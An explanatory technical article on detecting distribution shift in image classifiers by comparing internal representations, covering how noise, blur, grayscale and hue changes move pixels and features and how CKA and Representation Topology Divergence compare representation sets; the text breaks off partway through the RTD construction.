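# Representation distances as monitors of distribution shift: how they respond to noise, blur, grayscale and hue changes

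## Distribution shift, representations and monitors

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on a large collection of labelled pictures and then use it on new ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the classifier receives in use. The classifier still returns a class for every picture after a shift, so it can lose much of its accuracy without producing an error message.

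A camera at a depot gate might use a classifier to sort arriving vehicles into cars, vans, lorries and bicycles. As the lens mount ages, the focus drifts and the images blur over some months. Nobody supplies correct labels, so there is no way to count the classifier's mistakes.

Ageing and temperature changes defocus the cameras in cars. In *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*, Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects object detectors, networks that locate and name the objects in a picture. They modified a car camera so that its sensor could move relative to the lens, filmed a static scene of people, bicycles and cars at nine focus settings, and marked the true objects on the frames taken at zero defocus. Precision (the share of reported objects that are really there) stayed close to 1.0 in several of the models, so a review of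 only their detections would have found almost no errors. But recall (the share of real objects that a model reports) fell, and beyond 60 metres it dropped below 0.5, though the small size of the objects at that range probably accounts for part of the loss.

Even new camera modules differ slightly in focus, while the pictures in a training set typically come from a few cameras at one setting, according to *SOLAS 1.1* (Jakab, Herrera Vazquez and colleagues, 2026). In its optical simulations, detection got worse as the defocus grew, and training one of the detectors on defocused pictures recovered the lost performance. A warning would therefore be useful, because an operator who knows that the focus has drifted can refocus the lens or retrain the model. But machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently", according to *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an experimental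 comparison of methods for detecting distribution shift.

### Covariate shift

Write $x$ for a picture and $y$ for its correct class. The defocused lens changes which pictures arrive, but a soft picture of a van is still a picture of a van. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, define it with a source distribution $p_s$, from which the training data come, and a target distribution $p_t$, from which the new data come:

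$$p_s(x) \neq p_t(x), \qquad p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x).$$

Covariate shift changes the pictures but not the rule that links a picture to its class. Examples include dirt building up on a factory's inspection camera and X-ray images from a different acquisition system. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) also places corruptions that alter a picture's appearance under covariate shift.

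The mix of classes can also change while each class looks the same, which is label shift. This happens if the depot receives far more lorries before Christmas. The rule for assigning labels can change too, for example if the company decides that pick-up trucks now count as vans. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, call this concept shift and give the example of new clinical guidelines that assign a different label to the same patient. A monitor that uses only incoming pictures cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the pictures stay the same. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists this as a blind spot of input monitoring in general.

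Operators usually assume that the rule linking images to labels has not changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this assumption as typically unverifiable without an explicit test. It seems safe enough for mild defocus, but it weakens under severe blur, where a van and a lorry become the same grey smear and the correct class can no longer be determined from the image.

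### From pictures to clouds of points

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer outputs one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. The representation of a picture at a given layer is the vector of that layer's activations for the picture.

A network's representations of $N$ pictures at a layer with $D$ activations form a table with $N$ rows and $D$ columns. (If the layer outputs a grid of numbers for each picture, the grid is flattened into a single row.) Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) use this form throughout *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, their survey of methods for comparing networks. Each row gives the coordinates of one point in a $D$-dimensional space, so the set of pictures becomes a cloud of points, and blurring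 the pictures moves the points. If $D$ were 2, one could plot the points and perhaps see the bicycles in one corner and the lorries in another. Such a plot is impossible with 64 or 2,048 dimensions, but distances, averages and spreads work in the same way.

Monitors compare representations instead of pixels because representations are shorter and consist of features that the classifier itself uses. Length matters because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and standard statistical tests lose much of their power to tell two samples apart in so many dimensions, as Rabanser and colleagues note. Representations can come from different layers. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), which compares monitoring tools on aerial and satellite pictures, uses the layer immediately before the classification layer.

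Because representations compress pictures, many different pictures can share one representation. The distribution of pictures can therefore in principle shift while the distribution of representations stays exactly the same. Rabanser and colleagues say that such cases are trivial to construct, but speculate that they are very rare unless somebody is trying to fool the system.

In a fixed network, the later layers do the same arithmetic every time, so if blurring a picture changes its predicted class, the blur must have changed its representation at every layer before the output. But a representation can also change a lot without changing the prediction, as long as it stays inside the region that the classifier assigns to the same class. The distance between representations can therefore grow without any loss of accuracy.

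### What a monitor does

A monitor runs alongside the model. It computes a number from recent data, compares the number with a threshold and raises an alarm when the threshold is passed. In the notation of Guan and colleagues, the alarm condition is

$$\delta(P_{\text{ref}}, P_{\text{cur}}) > \epsilon,$$

where $\delta$ is some measure of difference, $P_{\text{ref}}$ the distribution of a reference set (a stored sample of normal data), $P_{\text{cur}}$ the distribution of the current window (the batch of recent inputs that the monitor tests at one time) and $\epsilon$ the threshold. For a slowly drifting lens the reference set has to stay fixed. A monitor that compared each day with the day before would find a tiny difference every time and never add them up.

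Much work on unusual inputs scores each picture separately, but windows suit the depot camera better. One blurred picture is weak evidence of a shift, since the vehicle may have been moving, but five hundred in a row are strong evidence. Schneider and colleagues make the related observation that in many practical settings the same corruption persists over a long run of pictures, so unlabelled examples of it accumulate quickly.

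The monitor can raise an alarm when nothing has shifted (a false alarm, or Type I error) or fail to raise one when something has (a missed shift, or Type II error). Dolin and colleagues want monitors in medicine to come with explicit guarantees on both. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed shifts. Repeated testing makes this trade-off harsher because false alarms accumulate. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm on any one day, then over 30 independent days it will raise 1.5 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 79%.

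The number of false alarms can depend heavily on the size of the window. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30-day monitoring periods with five common detectors. The data were a table of personal and income records, and the injected shift changed only the age column, so the figures do not carry over to images. With 50 records a day and no shift, the population stability index, a comparison of histograms popular in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it raised one on an average of 1.6 days. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two samples, almost never raised a false alarm, but with its default settings it also almost never detected the real shift, so a low false alarm rate alone does not show that a monitor works.

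A monitor can correctly detect a shift that is harmless. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish malignant shifts, which damage the model's predictions, from benign ones, which hardly affect them, and observe that computing the error on the new data directly requires labels. Deployed systems tend to lack labels, which, according to Dolin and colleagues, often arrive late, are expensive or never arrive.

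### Paired and unpaired comparison

Before deployment, an engineer can take 1,000 sharp pictures, blur each one by computer and run both versions through the network. Row 7 of the table for the sharp pictures and row 7 of the table for the blurred ones then describe the same vehicle. Comparing the tables using these matches is called a paired comparison. Standard test collections also allow paired comparisons. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced ImageNet-C, in which algorithms generate 15 types of corruption, including defocus blur, at five levels of severity, so every corrupted picture has a clean original.

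At the depot gate, the operator has no sharp original to compare with a blurred image, because the vehicle drove past only once, while the lens was out of focus. The reference set, from the month of installation, shows other vehicles. The operator can therefore only test whether the representations of the reference set and of today's window look like samples from the same distribution. This comparison is unpaired because the rows of the two sets don't correspond. Row 7 might be a bicycle in the reference set and a lorry in today's window.

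Suppose that blurring moves picture A's point to where picture B's point was, and B's point to where A's was. The cloud as a whole has not changed, so an unpaired distance is zero. Yet both points have moved, and if A and B lay in regions of different classes, both predictions have changed too. Unpaired comparison is also affected by variation that pairing removes. Two samples of normal pictures never coincide, because they show different vehicles, so the threshold must be above the distance that ordinary traffic produces. The unpaired distance may also rise if bicycles disappear in winter, even when nothing is wrong with the lens.

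Two of the measures tried on corrupted pictures, centered kernel alignment (CKA) and Representation Topology Divergence (RTD), need paired inputs, such as clean and corrupted versions of the same picture. Good results with either measure therefore come from controlled tests, and separate evidence is needed to show whether they apply to a live stream.

### Disagreement and error rate

To judge whether a distance means anything, one needs something to hold it against. Let $\hat{c}_i$ be the predicted class for the clean version of picture $i$, $\tilde{c}_i$ the predicted class for its corrupted version and $y_i$ the correct class. Then

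$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{c}_i \neq \tilde{c}_i\}, \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\tilde{c}_i \neq y_i\},$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. Replacing $\tilde{c}_i$ with $\hat{c}_i$ in the second formula gives the error rate on the clean pictures. Klabunde and colleagues state both quantities for comparing two models on the same inputs; the formulas serve equally well for one model on two versions of each input.

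For example, a classifier might get 10 of 100 sharp pictures wrong, an error rate of 0.10. If blurring the pictures makes 16 correct predictions wrong and 1 wrong prediction correct, and changes 3 wrong predictions to a different wrong class, the error rate rises by 0.15 to (10 + 16 − 1)/100 = 0.25. Disagreement, the fraction of pictures whose predicted class changes, is (16 + 1 + 3)/100 = 0.20. It always lies between the difference and the sum of the two error rates, which are 0.15 and 0.35 here.

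Computing disagreement requires the clean partner of each image but no labels, whereas computing the error rate requires only labels. The depot camera's operator has neither clean partners nor labels, and so would have to use a distance between representations or an output signal such as the model's average confidence.

### Monotone response and correlation

Corruption strength is the setting that controls how far a picture is altered, for example the width of a blur. A distance has a monotone response if it never falls as corruption strength rises. Without this property, a threshold is hard to interpret. If a distance climbs to 0.8 at moderate blur and falls to 0.3 at heavy blur, an alarm set at 0.5 would sound at moderate blur but stop at heavy blur. A useful distance must also rise over the range in which the classifier starts to fail, since a distance that stays constant is monotone too.

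If it does, the distance may even stand in for the missing error rate. Schneider and colleagues found that the distance between the means and variances of internal activations on clean and corrupted pictures correlated with the classifier's error. A straight line fitted to one type of corruption predicted accuracy on that type to within about 1 to 2 percentage points, but was off by about 5 to 15 points on other types in the same category. The same distance can therefore correspond to rather different losses of accuracy, depending on the corruption.

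Researchers usually summarise such relations with a correlation coefficient. Pearson correlation measures how closely two series follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank from smallest to largest, then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It equals 1 whenever the larger value of one series always goes with the larger value of the other, whatever the shape of the curve.

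High Pearson and rank correlations between distance and corruption strength do not guarantee that the distance rises at every step, unless the rank correlation is exactly 1. For example, at corruption strengths 1 to 5, distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 rise at every step. Their rank correlation with strength is 1, but their Pearson correlation is 0.93 because the increase is not linear. Distances of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 7 fall at the strongest corruption, yet their Pearson correlation is 0.92, almost the same as in the first case, and their rank correlation is 0.90.

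## Noise, blur, grayscale and hue as changes of adjustable strength

Whether a distance between representations rises with corruption strength depends partly on how the picture changes as the strength increases. Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Topology Divergence*, tested a small classifier with adjustable amounts of noise, Gaussian blur, colour loss and hue change. Each alters the picture differently, and a large enough change of hue restores the original.

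Write a picture as a list $x$ of $n$ pixel values between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). A colour picture has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has $n = 3{,}072$. If $x(s)$ is the picture corrupted at strength $s$, with $x(0) = x$, the pixel distance is

$$d(s) = \lVert x(s) - x \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(x_i(s) - x_i\big)^2}.$$

### Gaussian noise

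Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. It can appear in low light, as Hendrycks and Dietterich note in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). If $\varepsilon_i$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution, then

$$x_i(\sigma) = x_i + \sigma\varepsilon_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[d(\sigma)^2\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i^2] = n\sigma^2.$$

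The distance is therefore close to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. For a 32 by 32 color image and $\sigma = 0.1$, it is about 5.5 and varies by only about 0.07 between draws, because thousands of independent contributions average out.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the software clips any value that the noise pushes outside that range. A black pixel cannot get darker, which removes half of its expected squared movement. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, every value ends up at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a value that started at $v$ moves by an expected squared distance of $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(v^2 + (1-v)^2\big)$. That is 0.25 for mid-gray and 0.5 for black or white, so the distance for a 32 by 32 picture levels off between 27.7 and 39.2. Scaling up a single noise sample never moves a pixel back towards its starting value, so the distance never falls. If a new sample is drawn at each strength,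 the distance can fall by chance when the strength increases only slightly.

### Gaussian blur

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weight of a pixel at distance $r$ is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$, so here $\sigma$ is a width in pixels. The effect is easiest to follow if one writes the picture as a sum of waves of light and dark, each with a spatial frequency $f$ in cycles per pixel. Apart from effects at the picture's border, the blur multiplies the amplitude of each wave by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$, and the squared distances add up over the waves:

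$$d(\sigma)^2 = \sum_{f} |X(f)|^2 \left(1 - e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}\right)^2,$$

where $|X(f)|$ is the amplitude in the sharp picture. A blur of $\sigma = 1$ leaves 29% of a wave that repeats every 4 pixels, but 98% of a wave that repeats every 32 pixels. The longer wave loses half its amplitude only at $\sigma = 6$.

No term in the sum falls as $\sigma$ rises, so the distance is monotone. It grows slowly at first, in proportion to $\sigma^2$, then climbs, and once only the average colour remains it levels off at $\sqrt{n}$ times the standard deviation of the pixel values around that colour. If that standard deviation is 0.25, no amount of blur can take the picture farther from the original than unclipped noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ does. Low frequencies dominate natural images, according to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), while blur mainly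 weakens high-frequency features such as edges. A mild blur can therefore remove fine detail that a classifier relies on while changing the pixel values very little.

### Grayscale and hue

To fade the colour gradually, one can blend the picture with a gray copy $g$ of itself:

$$x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha g, \qquad d(\alpha) = \alpha\,\lVert g - x\rVert, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The path is a straight line, and the distance grows in proportion to $\alpha$ until the picture is fully gray. A common formula for the gray level is 0.299 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue. With this formula, a pure red pixel (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.299, 0.299, 0.299), which is a distance of 0.82 from the original.

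The *adjust saturation* function in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, fades colour differently. It converts the picture to hue, saturation and value (HSV), multiplies the saturation by a chosen factor and converts back. Saturation measures how far a colour is from gray, and value is the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue values. The pixel's path is also straight, but it ends at a gray as bright as its strongest colour, so pure red turns white and moves by 1.41. Pictures described as "50% grayscale" in two experiments may therefore have moved by quite different amounts.

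Hue is the position of a colour on the colour wheel, an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. A hue change adds the same angle $\theta$ to every pixel and leaves saturation and value alone:

$$(h, s, v) \;\rightarrow\; (h + \theta \bmod 360^\circ,\; s,\; v).$$

For a pure red pixel this gives:

| Hue change | Colour | Red, green, blue | Distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | red | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 60° | yellow | (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 |
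| 120° | green | (0, 1, 0) | 1.41 |
| 180° | cyan | (0, 1, 1) | 1.73 |
| 240° | blue | (0, 0, 1) | 1.41 |
| 300° | magenta | (1, 0, 1) | 1.00 |
| 360° | red | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

On the colour wheel, the path is a circle. In red, green and blue coordinates, the HSV version follows six edges of the colour cube, while a true rotation about the line of grays would follow an exact circle, with distances from the start of 0.82, 1.41, 1.63 and 1.41 at 60, 120, 180 and 240 degrees. The distance rises and then falls in both cases, but in the HSV version it does not always peak at 180 degrees. An orange pixel (1, 0.5, 0) is 1.50 from its start at 150 and 210 degrees, but 1.41 at 180.

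Rotating hue past 180 degrees brings colors back toward the originals, so a representation distance that falls beyond that point is probably following the image correctly. A test of monotone response should therefore stop at about 180 degrees. The size of the effect also depends on the scene. Gray pixels have no hue to rotate, so an image of white vans on gray asphalt would hardly change at any setting.

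### Steady movement in pixels, unsteady movement in a representation

Noise, blur and grayscale blending move the pixels steadily away from the original, but the representation need not do the same. Most image networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(x, 0)$. Suppose that one unit receives $x$, another receives $-x$, and the next layer adds their outputs:

$$h(x) = \max(x, 0) + \max(-x, 0) = |x|.$$

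Suppose a corruption moves $x$ from −1 through 0 to 1, and let $h = |x|$. The distance from the starting point is 0, then 1, then 2 in $x$, but 0, then 1, then 0 in $h$, because $|-1| = |1|$. A monitor that used $h$ would therefore measure no change at the strongest corruption.

The result depends on the layer where the distance is measured. Before the addition, the two units output (0, 1), then (0, 0), then (1, 0), and the distances from the first output are 0, 1 and 1.41. The distance returns to 0 only after the next layer adds the two outputs, which removes the information about which unit was active. A network might learn such a sum, for example, to detect a lorry's outline whether the lorry is darker or lighter than the background.

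Larger ReLU networks can fold their inputs too. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) follows a straight path through the input space and records which neurons are active at each point. *The Space Between* (2025) illustrates that two regions on such a path can have patterns of active neurons that are more similar to each other than either is to the pattern of the region between them. Still, a ReLU network can stretch a change in pixels by at most a fixed factor. The pixel distance therefore sets an upper limit on the representation distance, but a large pixel distance does not guarantee a large representation distance.

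### Early filters and batch normalization

The first layer of a typical image network slides small filters over the picture, each of which multiplies the pixel values in a patch by weights $w_j$ and adds up the products. Before clipping, Gaussian noise leaves a filter's average output unchanged and adds $\sigma^2 \sum_j w_j^2$ to its variance. Blur also leaves the average unchanged, apart from border effects, but reduces the variance. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour outputs 1 at a sharp step from black to white, about 0.40 after a blur of $\sigma = 1$, and about 0.20 after $\sigma = 2$. Since noise raises the variance and blur lowers it, a defocused camera in poor light could leave the variance of a particular filter almost normal.

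Colour changes affect the outputs of filters that compare colour channels. A filter that subtracts green from red outputs zero everywhere on a fully gray picture, while a filter that weights the three channels equally responds only to their sum.

Many networks pass these outputs to a batch normalization layer. During training, the layer measures the mean and standard deviation of each feature over a batch of pictures and uses them to rescale the feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In use, it normally applies a fixed mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\tau_s$ from the training data. If corrupted pictures produce a mean $\mu_t$ and a standard deviation $\tau_t$ instead, the rescaled feature has

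$$\text{mean } \frac{\mu_t - \mu_s}{\tau_s} \quad \text{and standard deviation } \frac{\tau_t}{\tau_s}.$$

For example, if a filter's output has a variance of 0.04 on clean pictures and its squared weights sum to 4, noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ adds another 0.04. The rescaled feature then has a standard deviation of 1.41 instead of 1, and the later layers receive values outside the range they were trained on.

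To measure how much of the damage comes from these outdated statistics, Schneider and colleagues re-estimated the means and variances on the corrupted pictures without changing the network's weights. This raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. Its accuracy on clean pictures is about 76%, so the correction recovered roughly a third of the loss. The researchers conclude that differences in means and variances can explain most of the degradation, but a recovery of one third seems too small to support that. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) found at about the same time that updating the statistics makes networks more robust.

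The shift was largest in early and late downsampling layers, which shrink the grid of activations. The set of images used to compute the statistics also mattered. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled corruptions and severities together, recomputing the statistics lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because one average cannot suit many different corruptions. Recomputing them did not help networks pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. The researchers suggest that such training can remove the shift in means and variances, in which case a monitor built on these statistics might have little to detect.

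A small window gives noisy estimates. Schneider and colleagues therefore mix the stored mean with the mean of $k$ new pictures,

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+k}\,\mu_s + \frac{k}{N+k}\,\mu_t,$$

and do the same for the variance, where $N$ sets how many pictures the stored value counts for. With $N = 0$, about 8 pictures were enough to beat the unadapted network, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32. Kimura (2025), in *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics*, derives the weighting that minimises the mean squared error of the adapted statistic. Other methods update the statistics as a moving average over successive batches, according to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey.

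A shift in feature statistics does not show whether the picture still contains the information the network needs. *Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators* (2026) corrects these statistics in systems that pool the views of several cameras. The correction helped under fog and motion blur. Blocking part of the view also shifted the statistics, but at the highest severity, three of the four trained models did worse with the correction than without it.

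Some newer networks use layer normalization, which computes its statistics separately for each input and stores none from training. In *Adapting Without Gradients* (2026), two standard adaptation methods left four such networks unchanged because the networks had no batch normalization parameters to adjust. An operator of such a network can still measure means and variances, but has to collect the reference values separately.

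*Mint* (2025) analyses vision-language models, which represent pictures and captions in a common space. In its simplified model, a picture's representation has a class part of squared length $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, an irrelevant part of squared length $d_{\text{irr}}$, and a shift $\delta$ and noise that both grow with corruption strength $s$. After rescaling to length 1, the class part accounts for a share of

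$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d_{\text{irr}} + s^2\big(\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + d_{\text{noise}}\big)}$$

of the squared length, where $d_{\text{noise}}$ is the number of noise dimensions. The share falls as $s$ rises, so the clouds of different classes move closer together. This response is monotone because the model assumes that corruption enters the representation in proportion to $s$, an assumption that the ReLU example breaks.

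### The five severity levels of ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

ImageNet-C applies its corruptions to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. Its public release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), contains 10,000 test images at each severity level. ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C each add four corruptions to the main 15, for checking a method during development.

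Gaussian noise is the only one of the four changes above that belongs to the main set. Gaussian blur is one of the extras; the main set has defocus blur instead. The software library detectors lists 19 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and neither grayscale nor hue is among them. The settings below come from another library, yamle, which contains an adapted copy of the benchmark's code.

| Change | Place in the benchmarks | ImageNet-C, levels 1 to 5 | CIFAR-10-C, levels 1 to 5 |
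|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ | main set | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 |
| Gaussian blur, σ in pixels | extra set | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1 |
| Grayscale blend | absent | – | – |
| Hue change | absent | – | – |

The corruption most similar to grayscale is an extra one called "saturate". Levels 1 and 2 reduce the saturation to 30% and 10% of its original value, while levels 3 to 5 increase it. A strongly coloured pixel with a saturation of 0.8 goes to 0.24 at level 1, 0.08 at level 2 and 1.0 at levels 3 to 5. The pixel changes most at level 2, so a peak in representation distance there would not mean that the distance is a faulty monitor.

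Even for one corruption, the same level number can mean different strengths in different datasets. The strongest noise in CIFAR-10-C ($\sigma = 0.10$) is weaker than level 2 in ImageNet-C ($\sigma = 0.12$). The levels can also be unevenly spaced. In CIFAR-10-C, $\sigma$ rises by 0.02 between the first levels and by 0.01 between the last. A Pearson correlation between a distance and the level number therefore depends on how the levels are spaced, but a rank correlation does not.

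Comparing levels across corruptions is harder still, because a noise level is a brightness, a blur level is a width and a hue change is an angle. Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge that corruptions differ in difficulty, and give the example that fog often hides an object's class more than a change in brightness does. To compensate, they divide a classifier's errors on each corruption, summed over the five levels, by those of AlexNet, an older network:

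$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

This makes scores easier to average, but it measures difficulty by one network's weaknesses and does not make level 3 noise equivalent to level 3 blur.

The benchmarks also leave gaps in the range of strengths. For *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) wanted to test networks on everything from clean pictures to pure noise, but found no release that covered this range on every dataset. They therefore generated nine noise levels, the first five of which match the benchmark. Checking for a monotone response also requires a wider range, since a distance can rise over five levels and fall beyond them.

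### Strength as people perceive it

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replace the raw setting with an estimate of how much a person would notice. The same setting can affect two pictures very differently: brightening a dark picture may reveal the object, while brightening a bright one may hide it. Their scale uses Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which estimates the information a viewer can extract from the corrupted picture as a fraction of what the original offers:

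$$\Delta_v = \max(0,\; 1 - \text{VIF}).$$

A value of 0 means no loss of visual quality, and 1 means that no visual information from the original remains.

They divided this scale into 40 equal parts and counted a part as covered if it contained at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered 43.6% of the scale for Gaussian noise and 56.4% for Gaussian blur. For noise, almost no images fell below 0.5, so even the mildest level typically removes about half of the visual information. This is a serious gap for testing monitors, which should ideally detect corruption while it is still weak.

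Shen and colleagues then showed 7,718 people pictures with 14 types of corruption, including noise, blur and a combined change of hue, saturation and value, but not grayscale. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the viewer chose one of 16 categories. Accuracy fell slowly as corruption increased, then faster after a turning point. The accuracy curves did not differ significantly among four kinds of noise or among five kinds of blur. Above a $\Delta_v$ of about 0.8, however, the 21 networks in the study performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, while people did equally well with both. Two corruptions of equal strength on the human scale can therefore affect a network differently.

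The scale has other limits. VIF suits corruptions that weaken the local signal or add Gaussian noise to it. Shen and colleagues consider all 14 of their corruptions to fit this description, which is more plausible for noise and blur than for a change of hue. They also fitted the accuracy curves with functions that can only decrease, so the curves could not have shown accuracy recovering at high strength. Finally, VIF compares each corrupted image with its original, so it can be used to space the strengths in a laboratory test but not in a live monitor.

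## How CKA and Representation Topology Divergence compare two sets of representations

CKA and RTD compare the relations among the representations in one set with the relations among the corresponding representations in the other, not how far each representation has moved. Both can detect a difference if a van and a lorry have representations that are far apart when the pictures are sharp and close together when they are blurred, but neither does if the blur moves every representation by the same amount in the same direction. Researchers developed both measures mainly to compare different neural networks. A test of distribution shift instead uses one network and compares its representations of clean pictures with its representations of corrupted versions of the same pictures.

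### Centered kernel alignment

Let $X$ be the table of clean representations, with $N$ rows for the pictures and $D$ columns for the activations, and let $Y$ be the table of corrupted ones. First subtract from each column its own mean. The product $XX^\top$ is then an $N$ by $N$ table of similarities: its entry for pictures $i$ and $j$ is positive if the two lie in similar directions from the centre of the cloud, and negative if they lie in opposite ones. Linear CKA treats $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ as two long lists of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

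$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, so 1−CKA serves as a distance. For a layer with a single activation, linear CKA is simply the square of the Pearson correlation between the clean and the corrupted values.

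Other versions of CKA replace the inner product with a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two points, such as one that decays with the distance between them. Klabunde and colleagues report that Kornblith and colleagues, who proposed CKA for neural networks in 2019, found no large difference between the version with this distance-based kernel and the linear version. Most later work uses the linear version.

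CKA's numerator is, up to a constant, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic for testing whether two variables are independent. Barannikov and colleagues object that two layers of one network are never independent, since one is computed from the other. The same is true of a clean picture and its blurred copy. But the objection applies to HSIC as a test of independence, and CKA, as a normalised score, can still measure how similarly two sets of representations are arranged.

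In practice, CKA also comes out too high when there are few pictures and many activations. For two tables of independent random numbers, each with $N$ pictures and $D$ activations per picture, it is roughly $D/(N+D)$. With 500 pictures and 2,048 activations, two unrelated sets would score about 0.80, so 1−CKA could hardly rise above 0.20. With 10,000 pictures, they would score about 0.17. The inflation should be smaller for real representations, which vary mostly along a few directions. Still, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language models, found that adding random noise to a representation could raise its CKA with another one, rather than lower it as a noise monitor requires.

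Klabunde and colleagues note that it is important to use a debiased estimate of HSIC, especially when $N$ is smaller than $D$. Debiasing corrects each HSIC term in the CKA formula, but a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) show that CKA has no unbiased estimator, and they study a closely related distance that has one.

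### Representation Topology Divergence

RTD starts from the pairwise distances within each set of representations. Let $w_{ij}$ be the distance between the clean representations of pictures $i$ and $j$, and $\tilde{w}_{ij}$ the distance between their corrupted ones. The algorithm divides each distance matrix by its own 0.9 quantile, the value that 90% of the distances do not exceed, so that the two sets have a comparable scale.

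The algorithm links every two pictures whose distance is at most a threshold $\alpha$. At a threshold of zero, each picture is its own cluster. As $\alpha$ grows, clusters merge, and a chain of links may close into a loop around an empty region. Whenever three pictures are all linked to each other, the algorithm fills in the triangle between them, so a loop disappears once filled triangles cover it. Persistent homology, a branch of mathematics, records the thresholds at which each feature (a cluster or a loop) appears and vanishes. The interval between these two thresholds is called a bar, so a feature that persists over a wide range of scales has a long bar.

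RTD uses a third matrix, the element-wise minimum $\min(w_{ij}, \tilde{w}_{ij})$, whose graph links two pictures if they are close in at least one version. Computing the bars of each cloud separately and comparing the two lists would not be enough, because both clouds might have two clusters but group different pictures together. Suppose a van and a lorry are 0.9 apart when sharp and 0.3 apart when blurred. The combined graph links them from a threshold of 0.3, but the clean graph links them only from 0.9. If no other chain of links joins them earlier, this discrepancy produces a bar of length 0.6.

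To find all such bars at once, Barannikov and colleagues build a doubled graph. Each picture $i$ has two vertices, $A_i$ and $A_i'$, and there is one extra vertex $O$. For $i<j$, the distances are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&d(A_i,A_j) = d(A_i,A_j') = w_{ij}, \qquad d(A_i',A_j') = \min(w_{ij},\tilde{w}_{ij}),\\
&d(A_i,A_i') = d(O,A_i) = 0, \qquad d(A_j,A_i') = d(O,A_i') = \infty .
\end{aligned}
$$

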